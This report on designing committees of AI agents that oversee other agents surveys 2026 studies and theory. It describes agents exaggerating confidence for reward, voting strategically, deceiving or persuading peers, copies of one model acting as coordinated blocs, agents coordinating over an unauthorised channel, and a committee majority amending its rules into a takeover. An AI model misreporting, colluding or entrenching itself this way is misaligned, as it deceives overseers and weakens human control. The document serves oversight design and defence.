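*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing whether language models vote strategically. A model acts as one of five voters. It receives its assigned ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and then casts a ballot. A program called an oracle tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120 rankings for five options, and records which ones would have improved the result.

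The benchmark contains 600 elections under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland. In exactly half of them, a voter can get a better result by misreporting its preferences. Each election comes with four prompts: an instruction to vote according to the model's true preferences, an instruction to get the best possible winner, a reminder that honest voting matters, and an instruction to act as an expert in voting theory. The instructions for the voting rule stay the same, so a difference between prompts would show the effect of the framing.

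The scoring separates willingness to misreport from skill at it. The last column below gives the results for ballots chosen at random.

| Result | Meaning | Random ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Successful manipulation | The misreport improves the result for the voter | 22% |
| Optimal manipulation | The ballot achieves the best result available | 21% |
| Near miss | The misreport fails, although another would have worked | 71% |
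| False manipulation | The voter misreports when no ballot could help | 93% |
| Invalid ballot | The response contains no usable ballot | 0% |

The first three rates cover elections in which some misreport would help, and the fourth covers those in which none would. The benchmark also sorts failures by cause, such as misunderstanding the voting rule or the tie-break. The Approve supporters' attempt under Borda would count as a false manipulation, because no ballot could have helped them.

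The version of October 6, 2026 reports only such baselines and no results for language models. Luck has to be subtracted from any future score, because random ballots succeed 30% of the time under instant runoff but only 13% under Borda. The neural networks' results would lead one to expect the reverse. A rule can be easy to exploit for a voter that has learned how it works, even if random ballots rarely succeed under it.

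Related experiments suggest that language models misreport when the reward is obvious. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of six agents that each proposed an answer and stated their confidence in it. The system passed on the two most confident proposals. Each agent gave its confidence first without an incentive, then again after learning that selection brought a reward. The answers and evidence stayed the same, but reported confidence rose by an average of 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with a neutral repeat of the question. Almost 96% of the eligible agents exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff.

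Penalising inaccurate reports helped only partly, and the arithmetic explains why. Suppose selection is worth *b* to an agent, exaggerating by *d* lifts it over the cutoff, and the expected penalty is η*d*², where η sets how severe the penalty is. Exaggeration pays whenever

b > ηd²

If η is 1, the penalty for an exaggeration of 0.1 is only 0.01. In the experiment, a penalty of this kind cut the average exaggeration to 0.07, but about half the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

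When Zhou and colleagues also cancelled the reward for selection and showed agents the expected payoff of each possible report, no more than about 2% crossed the threshold. Their method requires the system to know exactly what selection is worth to each agent. This would be difficult in an oversight committee that weights votes by confidence, because a member instructed to prevent data loss has a stake in the decision itself, and the system cannot cancel that stake.

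Agents seem more honest about their preferences than about their confidence. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents rank possible partners in simulated job markets and school admissions. The agents reported their rankings truthfully much more often than people in comparable experiments. But their honesty did not closely follow the incentives. One mechanism under which lying never helps an agent did not always produce more truthful reports than another under which it sometimes does. Agents may be more honest about preferences because they can easily see which way to exaggerate their confidence, while finding a false ranking that helps them takes some calculation.

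Agents also vote against proposals that would benefit them. In the repeated negotiations in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), they accepted only 46–58% of offers from proposers they trusted and 18–42% from proposers they distrusted, even though every offer counted was better for the voter than the fallback if talks failed. They might have rejected these offers to get a better one or because of who proposed them. If members of an oversight committee voted for either reason, a vote to block an action would be poor evidence that the action is dangerous.

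### Changing what the others believe

A member that cannot win with its own ballot may be able to change how other members vote. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested this with a representative agent that read the opinions of five peers and then gave a final answer. Some peers were adversaries instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. The researchers varied the number of adversaries, the models they ran on, and the length and style of their arguments.

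The table shows the representative's accuracy on questions about people of different races or ethnicities when the text does not contain the answer. These questions resemble cases that a committee should escalate, because the right response is that nobody can tell.

| Representative | No adversaries | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 90% | 79% | 64% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96% | 96% | 94% | 72% | 21% |
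| Gemma 3 12B | 93% | 92% | 80% | 46% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 88% | 47% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 99% | 67% | 55% | 28% |

Most of these agents, including the reasoning model o4-mini, resisted two adversaries but gave in once adversaries were in the majority. The results probably overstate how easily the agents are swayed, because the prompt told the representative to base its answer on the other agents' responses, so following the majority was partly following instructions. All the models are also much weaker than the best ones of autumn 2026.

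One adversary could gain influence by writing more. When the adversary expanded its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on questions where the text contained the answer. On questions without enough information, length made little difference to this model, but style mattered. Three adversaries who appealed to credibility, logic or emotion lowered its accuracy on these questions by up to 7 points compared with three who argued neutrally. Style mostly did not affect the smaller Qwen model. A committee can limit argument length fairly easily, but it is harder to remove persuasive language without also removing evidence.

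A lone deceiver is much more dangerous when members depend on each other for facts. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent saw only part of the evidence about a story, and the group had to work out what happened. Without deception, 72.5% of 360 runs ended with a majority for the truth, but with one deceptive agent only 14.2% did, even excluding the deceiver's own vote. About 85% of the difference had already appeared when agents first read each other's testimony, so stopping the discussion early would have prevented little of the damage.

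The representative in the other experiment could check its peers' claims against the question, but these agents had no way to check testimony about evidence they had never seen. An oversight committee would have the same problem if only one member could read the server logs. That member could mislead the other six about whether a backup exists, and they might all vote sincerely for the wrong decision. Giving at least two members from different model families direct access to the logs would make such a lie easier to catch.

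Agents that yield to the majority may not have changed their minds. According to *Silent Dissent* (2026), they still represent their original premise internally. A unanimous vote after discussion could therefore hide disagreement that was visible in the first ballots.

### Blocs of copies

Several members acting together can overturn a Nash equilibrium. In the plurality equilibrium where Block wins, for example, all three Approve supporters could switch to Escalate. Escalate would then win with four votes, and each of the three would get its second choice instead of its last.

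Human voters would have to agree on such a switch and trust each other to carry it out, but copies of one model can switch together without any agreement or messages. They have the same parameters, so, as Li and Hai found, they almost always vote alike when they receive the same input. A ban on private messages would therefore not prevent a coordinated switch.

However, a bloc whose members vote alike can still be ineffective. Suppose the three Approve supporters under Borda are copies, and each considers only its own ballot. Each finds that ranking Escalate last would be harmless, since Escalate would still lead by 8 points to 7. But if all three do so, Block wins. A copy that realises the others will reason the same way would compare the result if all three switch with the result if none does, and would vote sincerely. Under plurality, the same reasoning would lead the bloc to make the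 successful switch to Escalate.

An auditor can look for such opportunities in advance. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues outline an extension of their oracle that tries every combination of ballots a coalition could cast and checks whether some members gain and none loses. Three members ranking three options have only 6³ = 216 combinations. With five options they have about 1.7 million, which a computer can still check, but each additional member multiplies that number by 120.

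The number of copies matters more than any trick. Four copies of one model on a committee of seven control every plurality vote, so the committee in effect has one member. If the agent requesting permission runs on the same model, it may also be able to predict which arguments its overseers will accept. Ko and colleagues found some evidence that related models are especially persuasive to each other. On three of the four question sets, three Qwen2.5-14B adversaries did more damage against a Qwen2.5-7B representative than three GPT-4o adversaries did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable.

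Agents can also coordinate deliberately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated over an unauthorised channel.

A unanimous vote is less reassuring when members vote as a bloc, whether or not they intend to collude. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that checking unanimous decisions can bring the largest benefit when the agents' shared evidence is misleading enough. If seven copies read the same forged log, the vote will probably be 7 to 0, and a human reviewer with limited time might let it pass and examine split votes instead.

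### Is strategic voting always harmful?

Strategic voting sometimes improves the decision. Under plurality, for example, a Block supporter can prevent Approve from winning by switching to Escalate. Arguably, a committee should tolerate or even encourage such votes.

This argument is weaker for overseers than for ordinary voters, because an overseer's ballot also provides information. After the Block supporter switches, the record shows one vote for Block, although two members think blocking is best. The human who receives the case sees less opposition to the action than there is. The harm is greater if a member misstates facts as well as its ranking. If a member believes the risk of data loss is 2% but reports 40% to get the action blocked, the committee may decide cautiously this time, but its operators will misjudge both the action and the member. They may then lower the number of votes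 needed for approval, or ignore the member when it reports a real danger.

The seven-member committee also gains from strategic voting because the Block supporter's switch makes up for plurality ignoring second choices. This gain does not require anyone to hide a judgement. Borda, minimax and Split Cycle count second choices directly and elect Escalate from sincere ballots. A designer can therefore often get the better decision by changing the rule, but no voting rule can recover a warning that a member withheld.

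## Which designs keep a committee stable without freezing it?

A committee can stay stable without freezing if it sends disagreements to a human, requires approval from members that fail on different cases, and lets only people outside the committee change its rules. These safeguards take time and human attention, and they offer little protection against an error that every member shares. Most of the support for them comes from theory and from tests on artificial workloads.

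### How many votes should an approval need?

Suppose seven members can only approve or block an action, and each judges it independently. Each member mistakenly votes to approve a harmful action with probability 0.2 and to block a harmless one with probability 0.1. The committee's error rates then depend on how many votes are required for approval.

| Votes needed to approve | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions blocked |
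|---|---|---|
| 4 (majority) | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 15% |
| 7 (unanimity) | 0.001% | 52% |

A unanimity rule blocks almost every harmful action, but it also blocks more than half of the harmless ones. Each of the seven members mistakenly objects to a harmless action 10% of the time, so the chance that all seven approve it is 0.9⁷, or 48%.

The best threshold depends on how common harmful actions are and how bad they are compared with wrongful blocks. If one request in 100 is harmful, raising the threshold from four votes to five stops about three more harmful actions in every 10,000 requests but blocks about 227 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if a harmful action is more than about 80 times as bad as a wrongful block. Raising the threshold from five votes to six is worthwhile only if a harmful action is more than about 2,850 times as bad.

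Suppose that all seven members miss a harmful action together 10% of the time, perhaps because they read the same misleading report, and otherwise err independently as before. A majority then approves 13% of harmful actions. Requiring unanimity still lets 10% through, and no other threshold can do better, because every member votes to approve those actions.

Only members that fail on different cases can lower this floor. Suppose four members share one model and data source, and three share another. If the members of each group all fail together on 10% of cases, independently of the other group, both groups fail on the same case only 1% of the time.

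How much the committee gains from this depends on how the rule is worded. If any five votes are enough, it approves 7.4% of harmful actions. Also requiring at least one vote from each group would change nothing, because any five votes already include both groups. If approval instead needs three votes from the group of four and two from the group of three, the committee approves 2.4% of harmful actions and blocks 7.9% of harmless ones.

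### Approve, reject or escalate

A committee that can escalate doesn't have to treat every failed approval as a refusal. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, propose a rule of this kind for AI agents that change cloud systems. Several evaluators examine the same structured record of a proposed action, and each approves, rejects or abstains. The rule then works as follows:

- The committee rejects the action if a member with a veto rejects it, or if the number of rejections reaches a set limit.
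- It approves the action if neither of these happens and the number of approvals reaches a quorum.
- In every other case, it escalates the action to a human.

The committee of seven could set the quorum at five approvals and the limit at four rejections, with no vetoes. A vote of four to three for approval would then go to a human. The following results are for the original error rates and independent members.

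| | Approved | Escalated | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 0.5% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Harmless actions | 97.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

The committee approves as few harmful actions as it would with a five-vote threshold, and rejects as few harmless ones as it would by majority, but this takes human time. If one request in 100 is harmful, a human receives about 230 of every 10,000 requests, and only about three of those are harmful. Someone who sees so few harmful requests may start approving requests out of habit.

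*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene as one of the failures of such systems. Escalation also cannot catch harmful actions that all seven members miss.

The same rule resolves the deadlock among the seven members with fixed preferences. Approval needs five votes and rejection needs four. If the three Approve supporters approve, the two Block supporters reject and the two Escalate supporters abstain, neither side reaches its threshold and the case goes to a human. No group can change its ballots to get all its members a better result, because only the three Approve supporters prefer approval to escalation and only the two Block supporters prefer rejection to escalation. The votes are therefore stable immediately, even if members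 may revise them simultaneously.

Escalate happens to be the Condorcet winner here, but the rule would escalate any sufficiently divided vote, whatever the members' second choices. If one Block supporter had a veto, it could reject the action alone, even though five of the seven members prefer escalation. A designer could instead let a veto stop approval and send the case to a human. A single faulty member could then flood the human with cases but not decide them.

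A prototype by He and Yu has seven evaluators of five types. Two check the written policy, two check which other systems depend on the target, one assesses risk, one simulates the effects, and one brings in a human. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two types, and a high-risk action needs four from at least three types. For protected resources, the dependency checkers and the human also have vetoes. If a required type is missing, the system escalates.

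In a test with 10,000 artificial requests, the prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones, while a single policy check let 336 of them through. The test also included 200 cases in which an evaluator's output was malformed. If one evaluator's approval had been enough, 61 of these would have gone ahead.

The perfect score shows that the software enforced its rules against failures its designers had planned for, but not that the rules would suit real requests. The evaluators needed only 24 milliseconds on average, so they were probably conventional programs, not large language models. He and Yu warn that a quorum protects less than its size suggests when its evaluators share a data source or blind spot.

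### Could any one member have stopped the harm?

Under majority rule, a committee can approve a harmful action that no single member could have prevented. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, propose a way to design procedures that avoid this when agents act one after another. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point in the procedure, it had a strategy that would have avoided all harm whatever the others did. A procedure has *peer k-oversight* if, for every harmful outcome it can produce, at least *k* agents are responsible.

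The main example has six factories and three lakes. The factories dump waste in a fixed order, and each can choose between two lakes. Factories 1 and 4 share the same pair of lakes, as do 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four choose it.

If one AI agent controls all six factories, it can always save the fish by spreading the waste evenly. It is therefore responsible if they die, but no other agent is there to correct its mistakes. Now suppose three agents each control one of the matching pairs. After the first three factories have acted, there are two possibilities:

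- Each lake has received one load. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can receive more than three loads and the fish are safe.
- One lake has received two loads. Its fish die only if both of the remaining factories that can reach it choose it. Different agents control these two factories, and either agent can save the fish by choosing another lake.

Two agents are therefore responsible whenever fish die, so the arrangement has 2-oversight. Two agents are also enough to achieve this, with one controlling the first three factories and the other controlling the last three. Each can guarantee safety by sending one load to each lake, whatever the other does.

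Mohsen and Naumov prove that, in general, if some division of the decisions among agents gives *k*-oversight, then some division among just *k* agents does too. Their algorithm finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the procedure. It numbers each decision point by roughly how many mistakes still separate it from harm, then assigns all the points with the same number to one agent. Any path to harm has to pass through every number from *k* down to 1, and at each number the agent in control could have prevented the next drop.

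The construction shows what *k*-oversight would mean for a committee. Suppose a procedure has seven votes in a row, and an action needs four approvals. If seven members cast one vote each and the first four approve, nobody is responsible, because if any one of them had rejected the action, later members could still have supplied the missing approval.

The construction divides the same seven votes among only four agents. The first agent casts every vote until it approves once, then the second takes over until it approves, and so on. An action passes only if all four approve it, so any one of them can block it by continuing to reject it.

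Each of the four agents effectively has a veto. If they judge independently with the error rates used earlier and never reverse a rejection, they approve only 0.16% of harmful actions but block 34% of harmless ones. Peer oversight does not count these wrongful blocks as failures unless the designer defines them as harm. A procedure that never approved anything would satisfy the definition for every *k*.

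The theorem also does not require agents to be competent. An agent counts as responsible if a safe strategy existed, even if it could not find that strategy or recognise the danger. Mohsen and Naumov argue that oversight by *k* + 1 agents protects against collusion among *k* of them, because at least one responsible agent is not colluding. That agent still has to notice the problem and act on it. Copies of one model count as separate agents in the theorem, but the same mistake can make them all fail at once.

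The definition also fits simultaneous votes poorly. If three agents vote by majority and all choose the harmful option, none of them could have prevented the outcome alone, so none is responsible under the definition.

### When does voting again help?

Another round of voting can correct a bad result or create new problems, depending on the procedure. Each design choice below addresses a failure described earlier, but also has a drawback.

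| Choice | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Members revise one at a time | Members who revise together can swap ballots forever | Voting is slower, and the order can decide the result |
| Ballots are secret | Members follow the majority or check that others have kept a bargain | Members cannot respond to the count |
| The number of rounds has a cap | Voting never ends | The committee may stop before its votes are stable |
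| Members remember only recent arguments | Small differences in wording grow during discussion | Members may forget evidence |
| Ties keep the status quo | The committee changes a policy without majority support | A bad policy is harder to replace |

When members revise their votes one at a time, a random order stops a chairperson from choosing the result by choosing who goes first, but it does not make the result less arbitrary. In the seven-member committee voting by plurality, each of the four dissenters is equally likely to switch first, so the committee ends at Escalate half the time and at Block the other half.

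**Open or secret ballots.** A committee can collect the first ballots in secret and publish the count afterwards. The first ballots then show what members thought before they influenced each other, and members can still avoid splitting their votes later. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for large groups of agents that make their own rules, includes a similar step, a straw poll before discussion.

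Auditors need to see individual ballots even if the members do not. Ruan and Zhang would keep every agent's full ranking and look for rankings that are suspiciously alike. One of their measures is Kendall's τ, which takes the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. An Escalate supporter's ranking and a Block supporter's ranking agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

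This test works poorly with three options, because two random rankings are identical one time in six. The three Approve supporters would score a perfect 1 without coordinating. With 20 options, identical rankings would be very unlikely by chance. They could still come from uncoordinated copies of one model, but a designer would want to know about that kind of bloc too.

A cap on the number of rounds does not help by itself if members keep swapping ballots. The committee could also check whether any ballots changed in the last round and escalate if they did. But a member that wants escalation can then force it by changing its ballot every round.

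**Shortening agents' memory** slowed the growth of small differences in experiments by Shimao and colleagues, but a member that forgets old arguments may also forget the log entry that decides the case. A committee can avoid this by keeping the facts in a fixed file and limiting only the memory of the discussion. The evaluators in He and Yu's prototype work from such a file. It sets out the action, its context, the relevant policies, the risk and the limits of any permission, but leaves out the agent's reasoning.

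**Ties for the status quo.** Software can enforce a tie-breaking rule, but it cannot make an indifferent member vote for the status quo. The designer can only instruct members to vote that way and check their ballots. For a single request, the equivalent default is to leave the action undone. That is usually safe when the request is to delete a folder, but may not be when it is to install an urgent security fix.

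### How should a committee change its own rules?

Ordinary safeguards may not be enough for votes on a committee's rules, because a series of such votes can turn majority rule into dictatorship. A committee can require more votes to amend its rules than to make an ordinary decision, but even a two-thirds requirement may not prevent a takeover.

Suppose seven members decide yes-or-no requests by majority. As in Gafni's model, each member is equally likely to favor yes or no, independently of the others, and members keep the current rule when indifferent. Each member then gets its way 65.6% of the time. If five of them took control and decided by majority among themselves, each of the five would get its way 68.8% of the time. The five would therefore vote for the change, and it would pass if changing the rule required five votes.

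Requiring six of seven votes for an amendment prevents this. Under the current rule, an average of 3.94 of any six members get their way on each decision, and no other rule could raise that average. No amendment can therefore make all six better off, so at least one of them votes against it. By the same argument, a committee of five needs a threshold of four. The threshold must also apply to changes to the threshold itself, because otherwise a simple majority could lower it first. The drawback is that two members out of seven can block any reform, including one that the other five badly need.

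A separate body can decide on amendments, so that committee members do not vote on giving themselves more power. This body could consist of humans or other AI agents. A second committee running on the same model would add little, since it would probably find the same arguments convincing. Humans provide a more independent check, but they take longer and may know less about how the committee works from day to day.

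Expiry dates would limit how long a bad rule can last. For example, an amended rule could lapse after 90 days unless the committee renewed it. The renewal vote has to use the original rule and include all the original members. If the vote used the amended rule, and that rule had given one member sole control, that member would renew it.

Even a well-designed expiry date can't always undo a takeover. If a rule has made one of five members dictator, the other four can refuse to renew it when it expires. But if three of the five have taken control, they can renew the rule by majority vote every 90 days. Requiring more votes for renewal would stop them, but it would also make it easier for a minority to block the renewal of useful rules.

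The most direct protection against lock-in is to let humans dissolve the committee. To do this without the committee's consent, they need to hold the credentials that start and stop its members and to keep an old configuration that the committee cannot edit. They also need a plan for unfinished cases. An agent could benefit from provoking a dissolution if it automatically approved all pending cases, and operators might hesitate to dissolve the committee if doing so stopped all work.

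Who can dissolve a committee depends on who runs its members. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs alone, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that runs every member can dissolve the committee whenever it likes. Organisations that share a committee need to agree beforehand who may dissolve it, because each controls only its own agents. In an open environment, there may be nobody who can switch off the whole committee.

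### AgentCity, a full proposal

Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity combines many of these safeguards. It is meant for hundreds of agents that have different owners but share resources and divide up work. Agents make the rules for particular tasks, software carries out the tasks, and humans settle disputes and impose penalties. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain.

One design has three levels of rules. Humans write the basic rules and the voting procedures, and agents can change only the lowest level, which covers matters such as how to divide a project and what budget each part gets. Agents therefore cannot create a dictatorship by amending the rules, although a bloc could still use ordinary votes to favour itself.

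A proposal needs at least five sponsors. One agent publishes evidence about past performance. The members then take a straw poll and discuss the proposal for up to three rounds in random order. Every agent has one vote and ranks all the options. The vote counts only if 60% of the agents take part, and a proposal that misses this quorum can return once, after substantial changes.

Copeland's rule picks the winning proposal from head-to-head comparisons, with minimax as the tie-break. Software then checks that the proposal stays within the budget and follows the basic rules, and that the resulting contract matches what the agents approved. A human override panel can freeze operations, penalise agents' owners and amend the basic rules. The panel needs a quorum of at least five, and members linked to an agent in the dispute cannot take part.

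Some of these numbers would work badly in a committee of seven. If a proposal needed five sponsors, any three members could keep it off the agenda by refusing to sponsor it. The 60% quorum would also require five participants, so the three Approve supporters could prevent a valid vote by staying away. If approval were the status quo, they would keep their favourite policy without winning a vote.

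Ruan and Zhang had tested very little of this when they published the April 2026 version. They report a pilot with five agents and simulated contracts, in which the planned game produced conflicts over shared resources and different forms of governance led to measurable differences. The main experiment was still in progress, and the paper gives no results from it.

The researchers plan to compare four levels of governance, from no rules at all to the complete system, with 200 agents over 200 rounds. Halfway through, they will remove 20 agents with good reputations and add 15 hostile ones, five of which vote as a bloc. They predict that the system will detect at least 80% of such blocs within two rounds of rule-making. The five will submit identical rankings, which are the easiest kind of coordination to detect, and a fixed program will stand in for the human panel. Success would therefore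 not show whether the system can catch subtler blocs or whether real humans would respond as quickly and consistently.

The design also depends on trusting the agents that run the discussions and turn proposals into contracts. The planned experiment does not test what happens if one of them turns hostile. The researchers acknowledge that the system has no defence left if the human panel is compromised and most voting agents are hostile.

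### What do law and official guidance require?

European law offers little specific guidance on AI committees. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that the EU AI Act has no legal category for AI agents and regulates them as AI systems. High-risk systems must meet requirements for record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. As of early 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard for human oversight was still a draft. It is therefore unclear how far a vote among AI agents could help a company meet its human oversight duty.

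Nannini and colleagues name two problems that matter for committees: reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, may teach an agent to evade oversight, and a system's behaviour may drift after its release. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A committee that votes on its own rules would need at least a record of every rule change, so that its operators could tell which rule produced a given decision.

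Companies now have more time to prepare because an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Basic measurements are also missing. AI developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, and their staff may struggle to understand how this oversight works. Researchers still need to develop and collect even simple figures, such as how many times AI systems have subverted controls. For a committee, one such figure is the share of harmful actions that every member misses. An operator could estimate it by planting known harmful requests among the real ones, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of harm the operator planted.
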